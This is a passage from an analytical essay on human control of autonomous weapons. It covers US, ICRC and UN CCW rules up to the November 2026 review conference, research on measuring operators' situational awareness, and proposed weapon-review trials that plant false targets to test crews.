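The main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which Sari, writing in 2026, still cites in its January 2023 version. Designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and their training must teach them what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

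The directive therefore requires users to understand the weapon, and it treats area and time as relevant. But it does not define "appropriate", and a user can understand a weapon well without knowing who lives in the area it will search.

The ICRC wants stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with all those that target people. It argues for the second ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying it struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A user who launches a weapon against people can't know which of them will have surrendered by the time it arrives.

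For other targets, the ICRC would permit only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target when the user launches the weapon but no longer be one when the weapon strikes. A tank's status rarely changes in this way, so limiting the weapon to tanks reduces what the user has to know about the next few hours, although the user still has to know whether civilians are nearby.

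The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would ban using such weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It would also require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it lists measures to secure it.

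Those measures include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission while it operates. The measures also cover realistic testing, understandable controls, training in what the weapon can and can't do, and steps against automation bias.

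| | What the user should know before launch | What limits the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon works and where it may fail | A time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions |
| ICRC | That anything the weapon may strike will be a lawful target at the time | Only objects that are military by nature, plus limits on area, duration and situation |
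| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | The weapon's capabilities and limits, and its likely effects in different circumstances | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements |

The experts' draft best fits the argument about area and duration, because it limits every quantity in the calculation that a commander can choose. The remaining quantity is how often civilian objects that match the target profile appear, which commanders can learn only by studying the area. The draft covers this indirectly, because commanders cannot anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing something about who and what is there.

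Sari thinks "context-appropriate" can mean two things. It may mean that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable as long as the result complies with the law, in which case a user could know very little if the machine were reliable enough. Or it may mean that people must always perform certain tasks and only the rest varies with the context, in which case someone would always have to understand the attack well enough to judge its lawfulness. The draft requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human", but Sari notes that even this could mean that a person answers for the assessment without carrying out all of it.

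### What the September text kept and lost

The text changed several times in 2026. By June, according to Sari, the experts had added that human control need not be constant or direct, and that a weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The restriction to military objects was gone by August, when the ICRC published a paper asking governments to restore it.

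The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of its last session. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch puts it in the early hours of the next day. The dates may differ because the chair had proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock" until delegates finished.

Human Rights Watch gives the fullest account of the late changes. The experts kept a definition of autonomous weapons, the statement that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply. They cut the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as the passage on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United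 States in particular for weakening the text.

The loss of predictability and explainability is probably the most serious of these changes for the user's awareness. Users who can't see the target have to rely on knowing how the weapon will behave, which they can't do if it is unpredictable. Dropping design and development makes this worse, because engineers settle most of a weapon's predictability long before a user receives it. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate may limit the damage if it survived. It seems to have survived, since Türkiye mentioned the ban's paragraph on the last evening as part of the text under discussion. But the ban covers only the worst weapons, so it helps users less than a requirement to make all weapons predictable.

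The definition is fairly broad. The chair explained it before its adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of the purpose its makers intended. A weapon is still autonomous if people choose only a category of target and the weapon finds the members by itself, as the Harpy does with radars. If the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular military formation, a weapon that engages only that group falls outside the definition.

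This draws the boundary according to what the user can know. Officers who have identified a formation can find out what it is, whether civilians are mixed in with it and whether it is about to move, while officers who have chosen a category can't learn these things about an object the weapon has yet to find. But the distinction also gives governments an incentive to describe a large group as one formation, much as Article 36 fears they will describe a large operation as one attack.

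The states that agreed on the words also disagreed about what they require. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and should not imply constant direct control. Earlier in the year, the chair had described human judgement and control as necessary to ensure compliance, not as an obligation under existing law. Sari reports that some delegations thought the notion too vague and complained that governments understood it in different ways.

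The United States had wanted more flexibility on human judgement even though the text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. That is consistent with its own directive, which lets the Defense Department decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

### Two more years

The September report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, where governments had to decide whether to turn the report's elements into a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of that year.

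Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to negotiate a new protocol during 2027, in three sessions totalling 25 days.

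The conference did not adopt it. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Türkiye had said in September that the experts' work should not lead to a binding treaty.

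Under the mandate governments agreed to, experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was still open, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Stop Killer Robots thought the mandate too weak.

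The delay matters less for the user's awareness than how the experts use it. A binding treaty that repeated the September wording would oblige governments to ensure human judgement and control, but officials could keep disagreeing about what that means. A non-binding text that spelled out what users must establish about an area before launch might change practice more, at least among armies that chose to follow it. According to the conference's president, the experts will discuss which weapons governments can prohibit and which they can regulate. They could do both without saying how much a user must know.

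### No measure of awareness

None of these rules and drafts sets a measurable level of awareness. The American directive uses the word "appropriate", the ICRC's proposals use "sufficiently", and the experts' draft uses "adequately". No government would have to show that its users could answer particular questions about the area or predict with a given accuracy what the weapon would do there.

Norway's "more likely than not" standard comes closest to a number, since it means a probability above 50 per cent. But it describes how likely the target is to be lawful, not what the operator understands. It is also a low threshold for a weapon that an army uses repeatedly. In the earlier example, one match in ten was civilian, so every launch would meet the Norwegian standard. An army that sent out 100 such weapons over large areas should still expect to hit about ten civilian objects. Sari thinks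 looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake. That is a good reason not to put a single percentage in a treaty, though governments could still set different levels for a desert and a town.

The limits in the experts' draft, on area, duration and number of engagements, are easier to measure, and an inspector with the launch records could check whether a user had kept to them. But the draft gives no figures for these limits, and sensible figures would differ between a radar-hunting weapon at sea and one that looks for vehicles in a valley. Even with figures, an inspector could learn from the records how much freedom the weapon had, but not whether the user knew what was in the area.

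Outsiders have even less information. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A government could therefore claim that its users exercised context-appropriate judgement even if it had never asked any of them, before a launch, what else in the area might match the weapon's target profile.

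## How can an operator's awareness be tested and improved?

Since the 1980s, researchers have asked pilots and other operators questions like that one in simulators. They stop an exercise, ask what is happening and compare the answers with what the simulator was showing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 tools for measuring situational awareness. Three of them illustrate the main approaches.

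### Three ways to ask

Endsley designed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. In a SAGAT test, a researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and has the operator answer questions from memory. The researcher can mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the actual state of the simulation.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The operator hears that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers while the researcher times the reply. The idea is that someone who knows where to find a fact doesn't need to have memorised it. But operators can put a question off until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when they understand least.

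With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, operators rate themselves after the exercise. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes its ten items, which cover the demands of the situation, the attention the operator had available and how well they understood it. The usual formula is:

score = understanding − (demand − supply of attention)

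Suppose a drone crew in a simulator has followed a van to a walled yard after a report that it carries weapons. The people who wrote the exercise know who is in the yard and what is in the van. They might ask:

| Level | Sample questions | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many people are in the yard? How old is the file on this building? | The crew is watching only the van, or hasn't looked at the date |
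| Comprehension | Who uses this building? Which reports about the van come from the same source? | The crew has mistaken one suspicion for several pieces of evidence |
| Projection | If you fire now, who could reach the van before impact? Until when could you still call off the strike? | The crew doesn't know how the scene will change, or what its weapon allows |

These questions work with SAGAT or SPAM, and it makes sense to score each level separately because an average score would hide differences between them. A crew that counted the men and their bags correctly but couldn't say who used the building would be in much the same position as the Kabul cell.

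SART, which relies on self-ratings, would not reveal that a crew had mistaken a hospital for a barracks. With ratings from 1 to 7, scores run from −14 to 46. A crew member whose ratings total 20 for understanding, 10 for demand and 20 for attention scores 20 − (10 − 20) = 30, whichever building it is. The member of the Kunduz crew who was "100%" certain would presumably have scored well. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies find no significant correlation between self-ratings and answers to factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people may rate their awareness higher after a task that went well.

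Researchers can't pause a real strike to question its operators. Eye trackers work outside the simulator, but they show only where operators look, not how they interpret what they see. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, some of them at Finland's National Defence University, developed a technique for scoring a team's awareness through structured interviews after the task. Interviewers would have to check the answers against recordings, because operators can sincerely misremember events, as the Vincennes crew did with the airliner's altitude.

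### Do the scores predict anything?

A good measure of awareness should change when awareness changes, for instance when a researcher makes a display worse. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found that SAGAT detected such changes in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as she intended, and in 85.5 per cent of all 152. SPAM detected them in 64 per cent of studies.

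The scores should also predict how well people do the task, but the evidence for this is much more disputed. Endsley reported an average correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. A correlation of 0.46 means that about 21 per cent (0.46 squared) of the variation in performance goes with variation in SAGAT scores.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley selected results. She counted a study as a success if any of its correlations was statistically significant, and she averaged only the significant or nearly significant ones. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 participants has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three does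 is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent, so most papers would count as successes even though most individual tests did not reach significance.

When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of her papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation. Even 0.29 may be too high, because they found another 139 results that had been left out or reported only as non-significant, without a number.

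A systematic review led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 correlations between situational awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. The plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness scores may perform slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and also found a moderate positive association.

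Some of the spread in results probably comes from differences between the tasks. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), where people supervised groups of robots, higher perception scores were associated with better performance against one type of hazard, and higher projection scores with better performance against another. Performance also depends on skill, tactics and luck, which SAGAT is not designed to measure.

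The critics seem to be right about the statistics. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as the best method available, but much of its evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique. An army therefore shouldn't certify a crew on the basis of a high total score. It matters more whether the crew knows the particular facts that would make it hold fire, and whether it then holds fire. Freeze questions are more useful afterwards, for finding out why a crew approved a bad target.

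### Does "loss of situational awareness" explain anything?

Accident reports often say that a crew lost situational awareness. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned against treating awareness as a cause. As a description, he thought, it invites research into how a system's design affects what people do. But as a cause it is circular, since an inquiry attributes the crew's misjudgment of a target to lost awareness and infers the lost awareness from that same misjudgment.

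Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized such terms more broadly, using "complacency" as their main example. They argued that these terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker later called the phrase a "post hoc judgment" by investigators who know more than the crew did at the time.

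Endsley replied in 2015, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, that awareness is a state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows and from its result, and that researchers can measure it on its own. Good awareness only improves the odds of a good result, because a person can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and be lucky.

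Her reply works in a simulator, where the researcher asks the questions before anyone knows how the exercise will end. If crews who couldn't say who used the building went on to strike more civilians, awareness would be a real predictor, and if they didn't, the theory would be in trouble. (Averaging only the significant correlations spoils this, because it discards the results that could count against the theory.)

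Despite that reply, saying that operators lost awareness still doesn't explain the error in most inquiries. Nobody questioned the Kabul cell at four in the afternoon, so saying that it lost awareness of the car only repeats that it was wrong about the car. The more useful findings are that the cell treated each new event as confirmation of its first suspicion and that nobody had the job of arguing against it. The same circular reasoning could make human control impossible to disprove, because a government could credit its operators with awareness whenever a strike goes well and announce a lapse whenever one goes badly. To prevent that, someone has to test operators before the result is known.

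### What a human check adds

Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are lawful and 10 are wrong. One operator has independent information, such as a live view from a different sensor and a list of protected sites. This operator stops 8 of the 10 wrong proposals but also rejects 5 per cent of the lawful ones. Another operator, who has only the machine's information, stops 1 wrong proposal and rejects 1 per cent of the lawful ones.

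| | No human check | Sees only the machine's picture | Has independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes approved | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Correct strikes approved | 90 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Correct strikes rejected | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 10% | 9 ÷ 98.1 = 9.2% | 2 ÷ 87.5 = 2.3% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little the presence of an operator proves. An official could truthfully say of either army that a person approves every strike, even though one operator removes most of the errors and the other removes almost none.

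An army couldn't see the difference from approval records alone. The better-informed operator rejects 12.5 per cent of proposals. Someone who rejected the same share at random would have the same record, but 10 per cent of the strikes they approved would still be wrong. To measure how well the check works, an army has to know which proposals were wrong, which usually means planting some wrong ones.

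The better check prevents seven more wrong strikes than the weaker one, but lets 3.6 more lawful targets go. That seems worthwhile when the targets are suspected militants in a town and the army can look again tomorrow. If the targets are missiles heading for a ship, the better-informed operator lets four or five of every 90 real missiles through, and any of them could sink the ship.

As the machine makes fewer errors, the operator rejects more correct proposals for each error prevented. If only 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, the same operator stops an average of 0.8 wrong strikes per 100 proposals and rejects almost 5 correct ones, about six for every error prevented. Commanders will then be tempted to drop the check or tell operators to reject fewer proposals. The right choice depends on how serious the remaining errors are, since one of them could be a strike on an airliner.

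### A second source and a better display

The calculation supports giving operators a source of information that the machine hasn't already used. Suppose a colleague with a different source of information, but the same error rates, checks everything the better-informed operator approves. If their mistakes are unrelated, on average 0.4 of the 10 wrong proposals get past both, and about 0.5 per cent of the approved strikes are wrong. But together they reject nearly 9 of the 90 correct proposals.

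A second person adds little if both people watch the same video, because they will tend to miss the same things. Their sources need to be ones that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. In Kunduz, the air controller on the ground seemed to give the gunship's crew a second opinion about the compound, but he couldn't see it.

The evidence for consulting an independent source comes mainly from accidents in which one existed and nobody used it, such as the console on Vincennes or the hospital's coordinates at headquarters. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because inquiries seldom examine cases where a second opinion caused delay or was wrong. Independent sources also take time to consult, as Patriot crews found when they had to ask permission before firing.

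Designers can also make the machine display its reasoning and uncertainty. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this in 2016, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for every mission a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. The display showed the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with the agent's reasoning, projections and uncertainty. When the display showed more, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

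The result is encouraging, but the set-up favoured the display. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions, often enough to keep anybody alert, and the errors involved outside information, such as the commander's intent, that participants could take into account. The reasons on the screen therefore helped people who already knew something missing from the agent's first choice. If a sensor never registered a clinic, the explanation will leave it out, and an operator with no other information may find the mistake more convincing because it is well explained.

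When a display shows uncertainty, operators also need a rule for how to respond to it. Commanders reportedly saw that some of the Iranian target records were out of date and approved the strikes anyway. If the software had blocked each old record until someone looked at a recent image, the warning would have been harder to ignore, though the strikes would have been slower.

### Fewer targets and more time

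Some of the most direct evidence is for limiting operators' workload, and it comes from people doing something close to the real task. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, a simulator study of 42 US Navy personnel who redirected missiles in flight to new targets. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their awareness and three measures of their performance were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines when an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

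Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that when people used unmanned vehicles for inspections, their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as their workload rose.

An army could turn the 70 per cent figure into a staffing rule that gives each operator 42 minutes of work an hour. If a proper check of a proposed target takes six minutes, one operator can check seven an hour, and a system that proposes 20 an hour needs three operators. An army with only one operator would have to limit the system to fewer targets or accept checks of about two minutes. The figure comes from one missile simulation, so a commander would need to test it for other jobs. Very low workload isn't safe either, because people lose track of what a machine is doing when they only watch it.

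Giving operators more time has worked less well on its own, as the Kabul strike showed. It helps when somebody has a question to pursue and a way to answer it. Operators defending against fast missiles can't be given more time.

Control also requires the authority to hold fire, but that isn't enough, since Rogers had full authority on Vincennes and fired. Such authority probably does more good when holding fire is the default and operators don't have to justify their hesitation afterwards. The drawback is that a spared target may go on to attack people.

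### Training for failure

Training can improve awareness, at least among health workers. *Educational interventions to enhance situation awareness* combined 19 trials and found that health workers who trained in simulators had better awareness than those taught in other ways. The average difference was 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.06. Extra training in skills such as teamwork and communication had no clear effect. These trials don't show whether simulator training would make a strike crew more likely to notice a wrong target.

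In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a computer aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. During training, the aid occasionally failed for some of them, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's later advice, which is the change that people who approve targets most need to make. The training did not fully prevent people from following a false diagnosis.

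For a Patriot crew, such training would simulate the software mislabelling friendly aircraft as missiles, as it is known to do. The sessions would also include correctly labelled missiles, because crews who practise only on false alarms may learn to hesitate. Instructors would have to score missed threats as well as wrongful shots. The method depends on knowing how the system fails, which armies learn partly from accidents they are reluctant to publicise.

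Simulator time and extra staff cost money. Independent checks and holding fire slow attacks and let some lawful targets escape, so an army in a hurry will be inclined to give up those two measures first, although they probably prevent the most errors.

### Control in weapon reviews

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review every new weapon and decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In November 2017 the campaign group Article 36 proposed that these reviews should also assess whether a weapon allows enough human control.

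Article 36 wanted a new international duty to ensure human control, with reviews as one means of enforcing it. Some governments had argued that reviews made a new rule on autonomous weapons unnecessary. Article 36 replied that a review only applies existing law, so reviewers have no reason to ask about human control unless the law requires it.

The proposed questions follow Moyes's four elements of control. Reviewers would ask which unintended objects and people might fit a weapon's target profile, and what could make the matching less reliable in different places. They would ask whether the area and time of operation can be limited enough for a commander to judge what the weapon may do. They would also examine the procedures and chain of command around the weapon, because the same weapon can allow a good deal of control in one army and very little in another.

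Article 36 offers a set of smaller tests that affect one another, rather than a single line between enough control and too little. A weapon with a broad target profile, for example, might pass only if it is used over a smaller area and for a shorter time. This approach is sensible for weapons that don't exist yet, but it lets a government that reviews its own weapon answer "sufficient" on every test and publish nothing.

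*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes how a NATO research group turned six dimensions of control into requirements for engineers. The paper, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, does not represent government policy. The six dimensions are freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. One requirement is that the system must give a trained person the information to develop a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the current situation.

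The square brackets mark words that each project has to replace with a measurable criterion and a test, which will often mean trials with users in a live or simulated setting. Somebody still has to choose the number, but they must do so before the army accepts the weapon, when an engineer or a lawyer can challenge it. Boulanin and colleagues likewise want states to consider human control while researching, developing and buying weapons.

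### A test that an operator could fail

Such a trial would use serving crews on their own equipment, at the pace the army expects in war, with the headquarters staff who normally support them. Most of the targets the machine proposed would be correct. The rest would be plausible mistakes, such as an aid worker's car, a former barracks now used as a school, or a drilling rig that resembles a gun. In some runs, a warning would arrive at headquarters after the crew had received its orders, to test whether it reached the operator in time.

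| What the trial records | What would count as failing |
|---|---|
| The share of planted wrong targets that the crew stops, and the share of correct ones it rejects | Stopping fewer wrong targets than a minimum fixed in advance, or rejecting right and wrong alike |
| What the crew looked at or asked before approving | Routine approval on the machine's proposal alone |
| Answers to freeze questions, with the crew's confidence in each | Confident wrong answers about who is at the target |
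| The time from the first warning to an order that stops the weapon | Warnings that regularly arrive too late |
| For an autonomous weapon, the user's forecast of what it will strike | Strikes on civilian objects well above the forecast |

The last row is for weapons such as the Harpy, whose users never approve individual targets. Before each simulated launch, users would list what else in the area might match the target profile and estimate the chance of hitting it. If they estimate 1 per cent and the weapon hits civilian objects in 10 per cent of runs, they misunderstand the weapon or the area.

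The minimum in the first row should depend on the setting. A crew that stops 8 wrong targets in 10 might be good enough where strikes are rare and headquarters checks them again, but far from good enough in a crowded city. Reviewers could also run the machine without a crew and compare its proposals with the strikes a crew approves. If the approved strikes contain nearly as many errors, the human check adds almost nothing, however well the crew answers the questions.

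The trial needs many planted mistakes. A crew that stops 8 out of 10 could have a true rate of stopping them between about 49 and 94 per cent. With 48 out of 60, the range narrows to between 68 and 88 per cent, if the decisions are independent. But crews who meet a mistake in every fifth proposal will be more suspicious than they would be in service. If planted mistakes are as rare as 1 in 50, the army needs 3,000 proposals to include 60 mistakes, which is far too many for one exercise.

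One partial way to test operators' awareness comes from airports, where X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns at once that it was a test. An army could similarly plant false targets in routine training over several months. It should not do so in live operations, where a crew that approved a false target could cause a real strike.

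Passing a test would show only that crews with the same training can control the same version of the weapon at the same pace. Article 36 points out that a software change can fundamentally alter how people control a system, and that an armed drone needs a fresh review if it starts to take targeting instructions from a separate computer. Boardman and McNeish add that commanders may have to reassess control quickly as conditions change during an operation, and admit that this will be hard. Testing the crew on a short set of planted targets after each update would at least show whether they still catch the mistakes they used to catch.
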